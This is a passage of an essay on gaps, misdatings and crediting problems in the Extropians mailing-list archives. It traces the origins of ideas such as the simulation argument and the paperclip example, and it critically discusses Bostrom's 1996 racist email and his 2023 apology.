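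Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the messages from before 1998 were private, but Wei Dai found messages from 1996 and 1997 in the same archive. These were public because, according to More's announcement, the private period had ended in July 1996. A historian who relied on the 1998 date would miss almost a year and a half of public messages.

Not all members knew why the list had been private. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, guessed that someone had once tried to sell the messages through an online marketplace. He saw two advantages in the old rule, one of which was that people could speak with some confidence that their employers would not hear about it. In reply, More said there was no secrecy about the decision.

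The early messages may still exist on members' own computers. In August 1996 Hal Finney was rereading some very old ones, and *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)* reports that its sender had almost all of them. In a message that More quoted, Robin Hanson proposed that members send their private copies to one volunteer, with permission to publish. A program could then remove the messages of anyone who had not agreed, and any quotations from them. Muehlhauser still thought in 2012 that getting everyone's permission was nearly impossible.

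The missing years skew the record toward people who joined later. When the public archive opened, Nick Bostrom was a student and Eliezer Yudkowsky was sixteen, so most of what they sent to the list probably survives. Finney and More had been writing for years by then. If Finney had made a point in 1993 and Yudkowsky had made the same point in 1997, Yudkowsky would appear from the archive to have made it first.

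Printed sources supply little of what the archives are missing. Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993) has articles by Hans Moravec on machine minds in space and by Finney on electronic cash, but its 47 pages had room for only a few authors. Members who argued only by email in those years have left almost no record.

The archives have another gap around 2003, when technical problems stopped the old list and members moved to extropy-chat. A commenter on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* estimated that it lasted about a year and a half. It must be shorter in at least some copies, because Yudkowsky's paperclip message of 11 March 2003 survives and extropy-chat began the same year. But even a shorter gap could include the months between that message and Bostrom's paperclip paper.

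The dates on surviving messages are not always right either. *Extropians By Subject*, the index for August 2000, lists a first message dated 25 July 1996 and a last message dated 7 February 2036. The 2036 date presumably came from a wrong clock. The 1996 date is the day More announced the archive, so that message may be in the wrong folder. When two messages are close in time, quotations are a better guide to their order than dates, because a message must be later than any message it quotes.

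### Hidden pages, dead links and private talk

Even the public messages were hard to find, because the site that held the archive was set up to keep search engines from indexing it. Until Dai put up a copy in 2012 that search engines could index, a researcher tracing an idea's origin was much more likely to find a later paper. Dai's theory of observers was easier to find, in a different public archive, but Paul Christiano still rediscovered it independently.

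The everything-list is on Google Groups, so its archive depends on Google continuing to host it. Members have more recently forwarded essays there, such as *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*.

Most of the web links in the Extropians' messages no longer work. This most obscures the work of members who posted long essays on their own websites and sent the list only the links. Someone who emailed a rougher version of the same argument now looks like the more original thinker. Copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, can correct some of these mistakes.

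Private conversations are harder to recover. Bostrom tried out the simulation argument on colleagues at conferences, and his draft circulated privately before Hanson mentioned it on the list. Without Hanson's announcement and Bostrom's later recollections, the idea would seem from the archive to have appeared fully formed in March 2001. The paperclip example may also have begun in conversation, in which case even a complete archive would not show who thought of it.

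### Whom later works credit

In the acknowledgments of the 2003 simulation paper, Bostrom thanks twelve people by name, including Robert Bradbury, Finney, Hanson and Yudkowsky, but doesn't say what any of them contributed. Emlyn O'Regan, who had suggested a clearer version of the draft's last sentence, isn't among them. The notes cite Bradbury's manuscript, Hanson's essay and an article by Anders Sandberg, but no email.

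Bostrom thanks nobody in the paperclip paper. At least seven of its ten references are to work by list members: two by Bostrom, two by Yudkowsky, one each by Eric Drexler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the debate Hanson organized about Vernor Vinge. Again, none is to an email.

Bostrom (2005) gave the lists more credit in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. He called the Extropians list perhaps the most important part of the Extropy Institute's work, and named Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Finney and Hanson among its more thoughtful regulars. He wrote that the online conversations, at their best, were well ahead of anything in print on some points, but he didn't say which of these people had contributed which ideas.

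Bostrom thanks Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, among many others, in the acknowledgments of *Superintelligence*. The book's Swedish edition, *Superintelligens* (Bostrom, 2019), credits I. J. Good as perhaps the first to state the essential points about the intelligence explosion, and quotes him from 1965. Good had already made the argument in 1959, so dating ideas is difficult even when they are in print.

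Journalists and biographers usually mention fewer people. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* says *Superintelligence* brought philosophical rigor to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. This is fair to Bostrom but leaves out whose ideas they were. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter about Bostrom, credits him with both the simulation hypothesis and the paperclip maximizer. It also combines the paperclip factory from his 2014 book with a quotation from the 2003 paper, which doesn't start with such a factory.

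Most of this has innocent explanations. Journal editors generally prefer sources that readers can check, and the archive was hard to search. Thanking people for comments is also the usual way to credit informal help. An email may be a half-formed thought that its writer would not want in a journal, and Yudkowsky gave a similar reason in 2006 for not criticizing people's emails in print. But Bostrom cited an unpublished manuscript and several web pages, so informality alone can't explain why he cited no messages. More likely, he cited things people had written as finished works and treated the list as conversation.

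### Finney and Bradbury

That practice disadvantaged Finney, who did much of his best thinking in replies to other people. He suggested that computers might have to pass a threshold before they sped up research, argued step by step that simulated people are as real as physical ones, and worked out many consequences of Dai's theory of observers. He explained that theory on a web page, which is partly why people still associate him with it. He died in 2014 and is now better known for his work on digital money. *A double feature on the Extropians* introduces him as one of three likely candidates for Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin.

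Bradbury, who died in 2011, is little remembered, but Bostrom's simulation paper relies on his estimate of how fast a planet-sized computer could run. In the main text, Bostrom names Drexler and the physicist Seth Lloyd for similar estimates but calls Bradbury "another author" and gives his name only in a note. Bradbury's arguments about owning and erasing simulated people have faded too, perhaps because they were offensive and mostly weak. Yet they prompted Finney and Bostrom to explain why simulated people matter, and someone who reads only the later papers will not know that the two were answering Bradbury.

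### Bostrom's message about race

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, wrote to the Extropians in a thread about offensive ways of communicating. He said he liked blunt and repugnant statements as long as they were logically correct. His example was a crude sentence saying that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he wrote that he thought it was true. He added that he didn't dislike Black people, but that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to illustrate how they would hear it. He concluded that this style might be a poor way to persuade outsiders.

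Émile Torres found the message in 2022. In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes writing to everyone in the thread to check that it was real. Torres also asked Sandberg, who apparently warned Bostrom.

Bostrom published the message himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting, repudiated it completely, and said he had apologized on the list within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and could cause differences in cognitive ability. He left it to others to debate whether genes also contributed to differences between groups.

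Oxford University opened an investigation and told The Daily Beast that it condemned the views in the message "in the strongest terms possible" (*Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email*). According to a passage Bostrom has added to his apology, the investigators told him in August 2023 that they did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Those conclusions concern his character and present views, so they don't contradict the university's condemnation of what he wrote in 1996. But readers have only the part of the investigators' response that Bostrom chose to quote.

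Critics objected most to what the apology left out. The Daily Beast noted that Bostrom did not explicitly apologize for the claim about intelligence. Torres thought Bostrom was more worried about publicity than about the people he had insulted, and pointed to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom discussed the possibility of less intelligent people having more children. Bostrom also wrote in that paper that evolution was too slow for this to matter before other developments overtook it. Torres quotes Bostrom's later statements that racism is unacceptable, but doubts that they reflect what Bostrom and his colleagues believe.

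The critics are right that the apology is much clearer about the slur than about the claim. Bostrom wrote that the message did not represent his views "then or now", but in 1996 he had said he thought the sentence was true. The apology doesn't explain this discrepancy. He may have been showing off in 1996, or he may have meant in 2023 only that he had never hated Black people.

Sandberg argued that the message had become more offensive as attitudes changed. People of Bostrom's age replied that it would have been shocking in the 1990s too. A commenter on *Linkpost* pointed out that he wrote it soon after the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about intelligence and race. This may explain where he encountered the claim, but the dispute also shows that many people already objected to it. In *A Personal Response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, commenters argued over whether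 he had used the slur or only mentioned it. He presented it as other people's words, which is a partial defense of the slur, but he made the claim about intelligence in his own voice. These arguments became so numerous that the moderators of the Effective Altruism Forum opened a *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology* to contain them.

The message is some evidence about what was normal on the list. Bostrom knew the members, and he wrote that "many other persons on this list" would appreciate such provocation. The list had no moderator, and its administrator, David McFadzean, referred to "the few list rules" in the welcome message he posted in October 1996. In his principles, More called for tolerance but also praised people who question limits that others take for granted, and a young man could easily mistake offensiveness for independence. But Bostrom's quick apology suggests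 that he had gone too far even there. The other members' replies and a count of similar messages would be better evidence than his guess about their tastes.

People should hold embarrassing and impressive old emails to the same standard. If a passing phrase from 2003 counts as evidence that Yudkowsky thought of the paperclip maximizer, a paragraph from 1996 counts as evidence of what Bostrom believed that year. Neither is good evidence of what its writer believed twenty years later. Comparisons between members also have to allow for luck. Bostrom's message survives because he wrote it around the time the archive became public, while a worse message from 1992 would probably have stayed private. His message also led his employer to investigate him, the kind of risk Freeman thought the old privacy rule had reduced.

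In his apology, Bostrom wrote that it would probably have been best for all the list's words to be "buried and forgotten", because other people had since developed the good ideas elsewhere. That is true of many of the ideas, but some arguments about what creators owe simulated people seem to have no close published equivalent. Researchers also need the messages to check who influenced the ideas that did spread.

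### What new search tools can settle

Reading all 256,000 Extropians messages at one minute each would take about two years of forty-hour weeks. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, built with Claude in March 2026, offers a faster way to explore them. It turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and plots messages with similar meanings close together on a map. Readers can browse labeled groups of messages, follow a thread, or see everything by one author.

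The map is most useful for finding ideas that did not yet have a name. A search for "mind crime" will miss messages from 2001, because Bostrom had not yet coined the term, but messages about hurting imagined people should appear near one another on the map whatever their wording. Researchers could also use the collection to count how often members objected to racist remarks, or to find out whether an argument spread after a particular person repeated it. They would have to remove quoted text first, or they might attribute a sentence to someone who had quoted it only to criticize it.

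The site doesn't let readers search by meaning, and its tags depend on keywords. It covers only the Extropians list and its successor, so someone looking for the first record of an idea has to search SL4 and the everything-list separately. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that an idea was absent before July 1996.

Hanson's plan from that summer is still the best hope for making the messages from those years public. A program could now do most of the sorting, but someone would have to find the former members or their heirs and ask for permission. After what happened to Bostrom, people who remember writing something foolish may refuse, which would keep their better messages private too.
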